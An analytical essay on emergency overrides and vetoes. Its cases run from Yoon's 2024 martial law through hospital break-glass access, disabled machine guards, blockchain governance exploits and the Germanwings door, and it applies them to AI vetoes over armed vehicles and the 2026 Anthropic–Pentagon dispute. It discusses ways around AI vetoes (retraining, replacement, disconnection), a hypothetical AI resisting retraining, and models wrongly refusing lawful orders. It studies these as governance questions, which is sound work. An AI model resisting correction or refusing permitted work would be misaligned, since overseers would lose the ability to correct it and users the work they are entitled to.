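South Korea's constitution contains an emergency override and lets the legislature end it. Under Article 77, the president can declare martial law in war or a similar national emergency if military force is needed to keep order. The Cabinet must deliberate first. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay, and must end martial law if a majority of all its members, 151 of 300, demand it. Under martial law he may restrict the press, public gatherings and the courts, but the constitution gives him no power over the National Assembly.

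South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. There was no war, but he faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly and said he had to root out "anti-state forces". The martial-law command then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

The Cabinet did nothing to stop Yoon. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that he called eleven members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several of them later testified that he simply told them what he had decided. He notified nine others too late or not at all. The official proclamation was later falsified to hide this lapse and then destroyed, and a court held Yoon responsible. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the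 Supreme Court found, in a later judgment, that the meeting was little more than a formality and could not have constrained him. The president appoints the Cabinet's members and may ignore their advice, so the requirement to consult them was almost no check on him.

The Assembly, by contrast, could vote without Yoon's agreement, but its members had to reach the chamber. Police closed the gates, and some lawmakers, including the speaker, climbed over the fence. Soldiers arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get into the main building, while staff blocked the corridors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave soon afterwards. Yoon did not lift martial law until about 4.30 a.m., some six hours after declaring it.

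Several officers had slowed the operation or refused to carry it through. The helicopters needed the Capital Defence Command's permission to enter restricted airspace over Seoul. Its operations chief, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, testified that he withheld permission because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. This delayed the helicopters by about forty minutes, until his superiors in the army approved the flight. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out, and that he did not do it. Yoon denied giving such an order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command said he had received similar instructions and told the troops following him to stop before they crossed the bridge to the Assembly.

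These were exceptions in a force that mostly obeyed orders, at least at first. The troops had flown in, landed and gone inside. After his impeachment, Yoon also used presidential security forces, whose loyalty would normally protect a ruler from a coup, to resist arrest.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In February 2026 a trial court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. It found that he had conspired with his defence minister to send troops to parliament, according to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest. On 19 November it ruled that his declaration of martial law was unconstitutional and illegal, as News' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier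 Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026) reports. An appeals court will rule on the life sentence on 26 January 2027.

The November case concerned Han Duck-soo, the prime minister, whom a lower court had convicted partly for proposing the Cabinet meeting. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the judges voted nine to three to send the case back, finding insufficient proof that he had meant to help Yoon. Reuters' *South Korea's Supreme Court orders retrial for ex-PM Han* adds that they accepted that he later showed an intent to subvert the constitution, for example by seeking ministers' signatures on martial-law documents. Even after two years of trials, it was thus hard to distinguish restraining an unlawful order from making it look lawful, and an official has to make that judgment in minutes.

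These judgments were possible only because martial law had already failed. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their duties passively. That finding puts the people who refused ahead of the legal limits, but the two worked together. Without Article 77, lawmakers could not have used a vote to tell every soldier at once that the operation was over. Article 77 also meant that an officer inclined to stall had to hold out only until the vote, rather than until someone won a civil war.

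The motion needed 151 votes and 190 members were present, so it would have failed if troops and police had kept out forty more. Colonel Kim's forty-minute delay may therefore have mattered a good deal. It was possible because the special forces needed another command's consent to fly into the capital, and he was willing to withhold that consent until someone gave him a reason. In an automated force, the designers would have to build in the consent requirement, and whether the system withheld consent as Kim did would depend on whether they had trained it to require a reason.

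## What happened in hospitals, factories, aircraft and software

Engineers have built refusals into machines and software for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to coups. A hospital's computer blocks access to a patient's file, a safety guard stops a factory press, and a program holds back a change until a waiting period is over. These safeguards resemble the city's armed vehicles more than a constitution does in one respect, because people have to override or disable them and cannot ignore them the way Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Taney. Safeguards have failed both with and without an emergency override.

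### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals limit who can read a patient's record, usually according to each person's job. A nurse might be able to open the files of patients on her own ward but not the file of a neighbour on another. If an unconscious patient arrives and nobody on duty has permission to read his file, somebody must be able to open it anyway. Many systems therefore let clinicians override a refusal by giving a reason, which the computer records. People in the field call this "break-glass" access, after the glass pane in front of a fire alarm. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that in a crisis the need for information comes before privacy.

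In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital where staff used such exceptions so often and so widely that the researchers thought they should no longer be called exceptions. The log was too big for anyone to search for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons were standard phrases or no use to an auditor.

This counts against one premise of the rigidity argument, that a planned override does less harm than an improvised bypass because it has limits and leaves a record. The hospital had the record but could not use it. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a thesis that simulated the same problem, concluded that a large hospital could not review every exceptional access, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very big job. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, says reviews are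 ineffective unless reviewers have guidelines on what counts as improper access.

Wrongly refusing many legitimate requests makes improper overrides harder for auditors to find. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that staff ask for 10,000 records a day, the computer wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the requests, and staff override every one of those refusals. Another employee overrides a correct refusal in order to read a celebrity's record. If auditors check ten of the day's 501 overrides at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the improper one. If the computer wrongly refused only 0.1 per cent of requests, there would be eleven overrides, and the chance would be 91 per cent.

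The same would be true of the city's emergency key. The more often the vetoes wrongly refused, the more easily a plotter could hide one use of the key among the honest ones. To that extent the study supports the weakest-path argument. However, Rostad and Edsberg did not find that staff were abusing the exceptions, and most staff may simply have needed the files. Where staff had given informative reasons, the researchers could work out from them how to meet the same needs without an exception. This suggests keeping the override and improving the rules so that there are fewer refusals.

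### Disabled machine guards

Many factory safeguards have no adequate override, and workers disable them instead. A guard on a metalworking machine keeps hands away from moving parts, often by stopping the machine whenever someone opens a door. But an operator who is setting up a job or looking for a fault may need to watch the machine run with the door open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, collected general estimates from 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or company safety specialists, to find out how common bypassing was in Germany and why people did it. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) gives the average estimates, which were that workers had permanently disabled 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23 per cent, and that this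 caused about a quarter of accidents. These are experts' guesses, and the accident figure is particularly uncertain because official accident statistics did not record whether anyone had tampered with a guard.

The full German report, from the accident insurers' federation now called DGUV, also includes inspectors' descriptions of 202 disabled guards they came across while visiting firms. Disabling a guard took about twelve minutes on average. When workers had disabled a guard for a particular task, it stayed disabled during normal automatic production in 69 per cent of cases. Among the machines with guards disabled for set-up or automatic running, 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do the work with the guard on.

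Of the five cases, this one best supports the rigidity argument, and it bears on all four premises. The guards blocked work that people wanted to do, people did not tolerate this, they could easily bypass the guards, and their improvised workarounds stayed in use after the reason for them was gone, as a retrained system B might.

But the rigidity argument is about urgent needs, and many of these needs were not urgent. In the general survey, 43 per cent of the reasons people volunteered were about saving time or producing more. Workers also disabled guards for set-up or automatic running even though, on most of those machines, a safe method existed. An official override would have removed only part of the temptation to disable guards. The 202 disabled guards also don't show how many equally annoying guards workers leave alone.

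People got used to the danger as well. Inspectors rated the hazard from the disabled guards at 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.5. Nearly 60 per cent of the firms tolerated the practice. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to disable the guards.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a second survey, of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that 27.2 per cent of all machines, and 39.6 per cent of those in the wood and metal industries, had a disabled guard. The earlier survey had counted guards instead of machines, so the two figures don't show whether the problem had shrunk. According to EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), disabled guards injure about 10,000 people a year in Germany.

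Movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine, hinder work considerably, and 45.4 per cent of respondents to the newer survey said that workers disabled them frequently or permanently. Only 14.9 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less. This fits the advice in KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) to concentrate on removing people's reasons for disabling a guard.

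Where managers tolerated tampering with safeguards, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33 per cent, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and accidents from tampering were twice as common. Badly designed machines could explain some of this, since they would give workers a reason to tamper and managers a reason to tolerate it. Still, the person who can enforce a safeguard often gains when somebody gets around it, and in the city that person is the commander, H.

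### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk and Compound are financial projects on the Ethereum blockchain. In both, token holders could vote on changes to the project's software, which then carried out the result automatically. Beanstalk had a fast route for emergencies and Compound had none, but both lost a great deal of money within about seven months of each other.

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to keep a steady value. Changes normally had to wait seven days, according to LancerShield. An emergency rule let two-thirds of the votes put a change into effect after 24 hours, according to the security company Halborn.

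In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals to send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker and to a Ukraine donation address. After the 24-hour wait, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, which needs no security because it is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. The loan briefly gave the attacker more than two-thirds of the votes, enough to pass the theft under the emergency rule. Halborn puts the loss at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement from the development team, gives a figure of about $77 million, counting only assets that Beanstalk had not issued itself.

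Few cases fit the weakest-path argument so well. The override was easier to capture than the normal route, as the argument assumes, despite requiring a two-thirds vote. The threshold set how much voting power an attacker needed but not how long he had to hold it, so he could borrow the votes. If a lender charges 0.1 per cent for a flash loan, borrowing a billion dollars' worth of votes costs one million dollars. Anyone who had estimated the project's protection from the price of buying those votes outright would have overestimated it by a factor of a thousand.

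The attacker did not have to fake an emergency either. As Halborn describes the rule, it required a large majority and a day's wait, neither of which is evidence that anything is wrong. The wait gave little warning. Anyone could read the proposals during those 24 hours, but the majority that would pass them did not yet exist, so an opponent counting votes would have seen no danger.

Beanstalk's loss does not prove that every emergency vote is unsafe. The project's leaders, quoted by The Paypers, blamed the way the software counted votes, which did not guard against flash loans. If it had counted only tokens that people held before the proposals appeared, the loan would have bought no votes.

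The project had also paid for a security audit. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, found afterwards that the emergency function had let the attacker skip a proposal's usual life cycle. Omniscia said it had not checked the code that failed, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed this. If Omniscia was right, the lesson for the city is that inspectors who certified the concurrence rule last year have not certified an emergency key that the legislature added this spring.

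Beanstalk had a second override, held by its developers. They used it to switch off voting and pause the whole system, but only after the money had been stolen.

### Compound's seven-day wait

Compound, which lets people lend and borrow digital currencies, had deliberately done without such powers. Every change required a review, a vote and a compulsory delay. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the founding company out of the main decisions. Beanstalk's attacker would have found this process much harder to get past.

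On 29 September 2021, a faulty upgrade to Compound took effect, letting some users claim far too many COMP, the tokens it gave them as rewards. Voters had approved the upgrade with no votes against. People noticed the mistake within hours, but The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reports that the founder, Robert Leshner, said nobody had any control that could stop the payments and any change would take seven days. He expected a loss of at most 280,000 tokens, worth about $80 million.

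That estimate proved too low. According to a digest that Compound (2021) published two weeks later, users had returned 163,000 of the tokens and about 200,000 were still missing. Together these were worth roughly $104 million at the price implied by Leshner's estimate. As Morris (2021) describes in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, Leshner could only ask people to return the tokens and threaten those who refused. By mid-October about 45 per cent had come back.

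The case supports the first premise of the rigidity argument, that a delay will at some point do too much harm, but counts against the prediction that people will then get around the rule. They had no means of doing so, and the software kept paying out until the vote and the delay were over. They did not abolish the delay afterwards, but discussed stricter testing and a way to reverse a faulty change, which would be a planned override. They may have stayed calm because the loss was bearable. The missing tokens were worth about 0.3 per cent of the $18.5 billion that people had deposited.

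The wait also allowed time to catch a flawed fix. Within hours, a volunteer wrote a fix that would have switched off the rewards, and voters approved it by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221. He cancelled it before it took effect because it would have blocked transactions and broken other companies' services. A better fix replaced it on 8 October, nine days after the mistake. With an unlimited override, the first version might have taken effect on the first evening. That would probably still have cost less than losing the tokens, though the other services would have borne some of the losses.

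Some projects give an emergency council the power to pause payments and nothing more. Such a power would have prevented most of the loss without letting anyone rush new code through. Like the city's off-switch, it would have added a veto without removing any. Someone could have misused it to delay rewards that users had earned, but not to take them.

Two cases cannot show which mistake is more common. Thefts and leaks make the news, but emergency votes that fix a fault in time and attackers who give up when they see a mandatory delay do not.

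### The cockpit door on Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked himself in the cockpit and flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), the French investigators' report, describes how the cockpit door worked.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that could withstand bullets and forced entry. Since pilots sometimes collapse, the crew also needed a way in from the cabin. On this aircraft, they could enter an emergency code that sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds and then briefly unlocked the door. A conscious pilot could refuse by setting a switch to "lock", which disabled the keypad for five minutes. He could repeat this as often as he liked. The code therefore overrode the lock, and the switch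 let the person inside veto the override. The veto is useful if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

The captain left the cockpit at about 9:30 GMT. Within thirty seconds, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Four minutes after the captain left, someone asked to come in and the buzzer sounded for one second. The recorder later picked up calls on the interphone, knocking, a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened and, in the last two minutes, violent blows. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes after the descent began.

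BEA's timeline does not include the 15-second buzzer that the emergency code would have set off, although people often describe the co-pilot as having refused the code. Somebody may still have entered it, because if the co-pilot had disabled the keypad, the code would have had no effect and made no sound. The design let the co-pilot override the code in either case.

This case bears on the rigidity argument much as Compound does, but the result was far worse. A wrongful refusal did enormous harm, and people on the spot tried desperately to get past it but failed because the door was strong enough. The authorities kept the door, although the rigidity argument implies that they would soon get rid of it. A rigid safeguard can survive a terrible failure if people believe that it prevents worse ones. A German government task force recommended no short-term change to the lock, and BEA made no recommendation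 about the door either, because it considered attacks from the cabin a greater threat than a pilot's suicide.

In 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight became incoherent, left the cockpit and then tried to get back in with his code, shouting about terrorists. His first officer, who was inside with another pilot, landed safely. The following year the captain of a Mozambican airliner apparently waited until his co-pilot had gone to the toilet, then flew the aircraft into the ground in Namibia while somebody knocked at the cockpit door. Thirty-three people died. The door's designers had assumed that danger would come from the cabin, and BEA concluded that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides".

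BEA considered several ways to let a pilot back into the cockpit when the pilot inside refuses, such as a fingerprint reader or a key the departing pilot would take with him. It thought each would weaken security or add cost for little benefit. A hijacker can force a pilot to use a fingerprint reader as easily as to reveal a code.

European regulators instead advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. This added a check inside the cockpit but did not make it easier for anyone outside to get in. BEA thought the rule would make suicide harder, but pointed out that pilots had deliberately crashed airliners with a colleague beside them, and that the rule lets one more person into the cockpit.

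### When refusals become routine

In the hospital and the factories, the safeguards hindered people's work every day, and bypassing them became normal. Overrides and bypasses spread most readily where refusals are frequent, mostly mistaken and easy to get past. The machine survey supports this best, because the guards that hindered work most were also the ones people most often reported as disabled.

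This could happen even with an armed AI system, because most orders to a city's vehicles would have nothing to do with rebels. Suppose the commander gives twenty routine orders a day, for patrols, repairs and exercises, and each of the three AI systems wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them. The vetoes would block about 430 lawful orders a year. If the emergency key could release all of these, E would turn it more than once a day and would probably have stopped reading the orders by the end of the year.

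Reserving the key for attacks on the city would prevent that, but the 430 refusals would remain, and the people dealing with them might do what the machine operators did. It would be better to exempt unarmed movements from the vetoes, or to have a slow, ordinary appeal for refusals that can wait until morning. Either would leave the key for cases rare enough that parliament could examine every one.

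### Who is left inside

Removing an override leaves control of the outcome with whoever the existing arrangement already favours. On the Germanwings flight, this was the co-pilot. At Compound, it was the users whom the faulty code allowed to claim too much, and for nine days no majority could stop them.

In the city without an emergency key, it would be the people who can influence A, B and C from within: the companies that train the systems, the engineers who maintain them and perhaps an official who approves their updates. A corrupt engineer at one of the three companies would have a veto that nobody could lawfully override.

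Still, the city's concurrence rule is safer than the cockpit in one way. The co-pilot's power to refuse was so deadly because he also had the controls, so nobody could stop him or act in his place. Under the concurrence rule, someone who captures A gains only the power to refuse. Under partition, he would also control A's vehicles, which would put him much closer to the co-pilot's position. It is therefore more important under partition to have a way to stop the vehicles from outside, and the people inside should not be able to refuse it.

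Who should have the final say also depends on where the danger is likely to come from. Regulators gave it to pilots because they feared passengers more than pilots. For armed forces, insiders are probably the greater danger, because coups come from inside the regime, from the people a government would naturally trust with its safeguards.

### From accidents to a contest for power

The hospital clinicians wanted to treat patients, and the factory operators wanted to finish a job. Their behaviour is good evidence about how ordinary people treat a safeguard that is often wrong, and this applies to any armed force with a large staff. It is much weaker evidence about capture, because nobody there was trying to seize anything or working patiently to corrupt the people who held the override.

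Beanstalk's adversary was determined but had limited power. The attacker could borrow votes but could not appoint the auditors, dismiss the developers or send the police to objectors' homes. A president plotting to stay in power might do all three. An override that would have stopped Beanstalk's attacker, such as one that counted only votes held in advance, would do little against someone who had spent two years filling the committee.

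The frequencies transfer least well to AI vetoes. The German surveys cover thousands of machines in daily use, whereas a city may face an armed uprising once in a generation, so neither the 37 per cent figure for disabled guards nor the one-quarter figure for accidents indicates how often an AI veto would fail. The reasoning about who can act and who can stop them transfers better, because it does not depend on the number of machines or people's motives.

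Unlike a successful coup, a failure in a factory or an aircraft also doesn't put anyone in charge of the people who investigate it, so they can correct the safeguard afterwards. When a machine guard fails and a worker loses his hand, an inspector can visit the factory. When an airliner crashes, investigators from other countries can read its recorders and publish what they find.

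## Whether an AI veto can exist without any override

The Germanwings captain could not get through the cockpit door because nobody on board could take it apart in ten minutes. A mechanic with a day and the right tools could have removed it. An AI system's veto over a city's armed vehicles has a similar limit. Its refusal may hold for a night, but anyone who trained the system, runs its computers or pays for it may be able to end the refusal, even if no rule gives them that power.

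### Retraining, replacement and disconnection

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who can change B's weights can make B accept an order it would have refused. Anyone who decides which model the vehicles consult can replace B with a more compliant one. Anyone who controls B's electricity or network connection can switch it off. A government that buys its AI from companies can also let a contract lapse and buy from another company, which takes no technical skill and usually breaks no law.

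Switching off system B does not by itself get around a concurrence rule, because B cannot approve anything while it is off, and vehicles that need its approval stay parked. Switching B off removes its veto only if the vehicles can move with the approval of whichever systems are still running. Designers might allow this so that a power cut could not disarm the city. Under partition, switching B off disables B's vehicles, and a plotter who already controls A might need nothing more.

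A government can have a model disconnected without touching the machines. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two models that the AI company Anthropic had released little more than a week earlier. Masnick (2026) reports that Anthropic then shut off access to both. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as an order to halt foreign use.

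So there is always some way around an AI veto, even if the law provides no override. Under the city's law, the only minimal winning coalition is {H, A, B, C}. But if a team of engineers can retrain A, B and C, then H and the engineers are also a winning coalition, although no law lists them. "No override" can therefore mean only that there is no easy, quick or secret way to override the veto.

### Making a bypass expensive

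Designers can make the veto much harder to override. A sealed chip in each vehicle could reject any model without a valid digital signature, and that signature could require the consent of the developer, a court and a committee of parliament. The law could make tampering a crime and bar a new model from voting on orders for thirty days after it is installed.

Somebody controls each of these controls. A factory makes the chips, somebody appoints the judges, and H's technicians might replace a sealed chip. Adding more controls only shifts the problem to other people, and eventually to those with tools and access to the vehicles.

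But by the weakest-path argument, a bypass is harmless if it would take a plotter longer than capturing the three AI systems. If one engineer can retrain all three in an afternoon, the veto protects the city for only an afternoon.

The number of people needed for a bypass matters as well as the time it takes. Suppose each person a plotter recruits has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting him. If he needs three engineers, the chance that at least one reports him is 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). If he needs forty mechanics to go from vehicle to vehicle, the chance is 87 per cent. Coups have been difficult partly because they needed the cooperation of so many soldiers and officials, and a bypass that takes forty people restores some of that difficulty.

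The thirty-day wait that would stop a plotter from retraining B on the night of a coup would also stop a lawful government from correcting B while rebels marched on parliament. The harder the designers make it to override or change B, the more the city depends on B being right.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers are hard to guard against because they control training from the start. Anthropic addresses this in the constitution for its AI model, Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct the company tries to train into Claude. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. Like Forethought, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power used to require, and it wants Claude to refuse in their place.

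Claude is supposed to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering whether the person is using fair methods, such as winning elections, or fraud and coercion. It should also consider whether courts and a free press can still hold the person to account, and whether they are acting openly. Most cases call for judgement, but helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts is one of a few things Claude's constitution forbids absolutely.

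In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it should not deceive the people who oversee it, sabotage their work or copy itself out of their reach. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that people inside Anthropic are evading the company's official processes, it should stop helping and become passive, but even then it should not resist retraining. Anthropic reasons that people need to be able to correct a model because imperfect training could give it bad values without anyone noticing.

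A model that followed this constitution would refuse a plotter's order but let his engineers retrain it. The rule about refusing Anthropic applies only to a model that has learned it, and Anthropic could train the next model differently. A model that resisted retraining would make this bypass harder, but it would also make wrong refusals harder to correct. Refusing orders without resisting retraining seems safer, though it lets whoever controls training remove the veto.

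The constitution is also weak evidence about how a military model would behave. It describes how Anthropic wants its general-access models to behave, which training may not fully achieve, and it doesn't cover other models. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

### Two restrictions and a deadline

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mainly about a contract. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions made for national security. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations,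 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these terms were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

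On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that the Department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act this way would have been an override under existing law. Its legal strength remains untested because, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the day of the deadline.

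Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The formal designations followed in early March, under two separate laws.

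Anthropic probably did not have such a veto. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Department was using Claude. After delivering a model, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, it had to train a new model, which the Department would test before deciding whether to use it. The restrictions therefore depended on the Department keeping its promises, and Anthropic might not have found out if the Department had broken them.

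Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic wanted an "operational veto" and a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. On his account, Anthropic had offered an override that only Anthropic could grant. A commander under fire would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

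### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favour. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Judge Lin found that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage or subversion. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond.

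The government changed its explanation during the case. At first it warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. When it could produce no evidence of this, it argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. Its conduct also did not suggest much fear of sabotage. The day after the designation was complete, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

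But Lin also stressed that the Department was free to choose its AI vendor. Her ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to compete for other federal work, but it did not protect the two restrictions, which the Department could avoid by buying from another vendor.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of the company's motives. The majority also accepted that the Department could cut all ties with Anthropic instead of slowly reviewing each use of Claude.

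The majority relied partly on two incidents. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a military operation would violate its terms. Lin's account of both is milder. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other case, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei then assured the Department that the company did not object.

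The two courts' views of the technology conflict less than they appear to. Mondaq reports that the D.C. Circuit thought Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A supplier that cannot reach a model in use has still shaped what the model will refuse. In MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas describes the Department's worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Such a refusal would resemble the vetoes of A, B and C much more than a contract term does.

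Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage mentioned beside it. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

If the ruling stands, the Department could probably exclude a company for training its models to refuse unlawful orders, unless the Department had agreed to the refusals. American military AI could then have a lasting distributed veto only if Congress required one or the Department chose to bind itself.

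On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, by the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

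### The Department's case

The Department's strongest point is that if a model that helps run an air defence system refuses a lawful order during an attack, people may die before anyone can replace it. The D.C. Circuit found this fear reasonable, and the tests in which models wrongly refused military questions suggest that it is. Testing before deployment reduces the danger but may miss the situation in which the model refuses.

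Its other point is that the president and Congress should decide because Americans elect them, and nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor who can withhold or condition an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This should worry anyone who fears a coup, because a company that can halt an army can use that power to bargain with the government, and the head of the company might be the one plotting the coup.

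The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view. The conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes the end of the opinion, which describes the risks that overly constrained models could shut down during an operation and that unconstrained ones could pick the wrong targets for lethal force. Katsas concluded that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance these risks. Amodei had accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he disagreed about whether a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

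The Department's position does not fully address the danger of a coup. "All lawful uses" leaves the Department to decide, at least at first, which uses are lawful, and a president who is seizing power will say his orders are lawful. Yoon claimed a constitutional power when he sent troops to South Korea's parliament, and the courts rejected that claim only after the attempt had failed.

Congress could meet the democratic objection by writing the two restrictions into law. Elected representatives would then set the limits, and a system that refused to break them would be enforcing the law rather than a company's policy. The safety objection would remain, since the system might still misjudge which orders the law allowed.

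### Vendors that can replace one another

The Department could still get AI from other vendors after Anthropic refused. OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the break, and several other vendors made agreements with it in May 2026. If any one of these vendors can do the work, each minimal winning coalition consists of the Department and one vendor. No vendor belongs to every coalition, so none has a veto. If the work needed every vendor's approval, the only minimal winning coalition would be the Department and all the vendors, and each vendor would have a veto.

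Suppose five vendors each independently have an 80 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful use and a 2 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a lawful one.

| Arrangement | Chance that refusals block an unlawful use | Chance that refusals block a lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Any one vendor is enough | 33% | almost zero |
| All five must agree | 99.97% | 9.6% |

The 33 per cent is probably too high, because the Department's contract terms would favour the vendors least likely to refuse. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. A vendor that insists on conditions will lose the contract before anyone gives an order, and the Department needs only one willing vendor.

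Forethought's proposal to buy military AI from several providers would limit what one corrupt provider can do, but it would not stop a corrupt buyer from turning to whichever provider will obey. To stop the buyer, the weapons must require approval from several providers, and the buyer must be unable to drop that requirement from the next contract.

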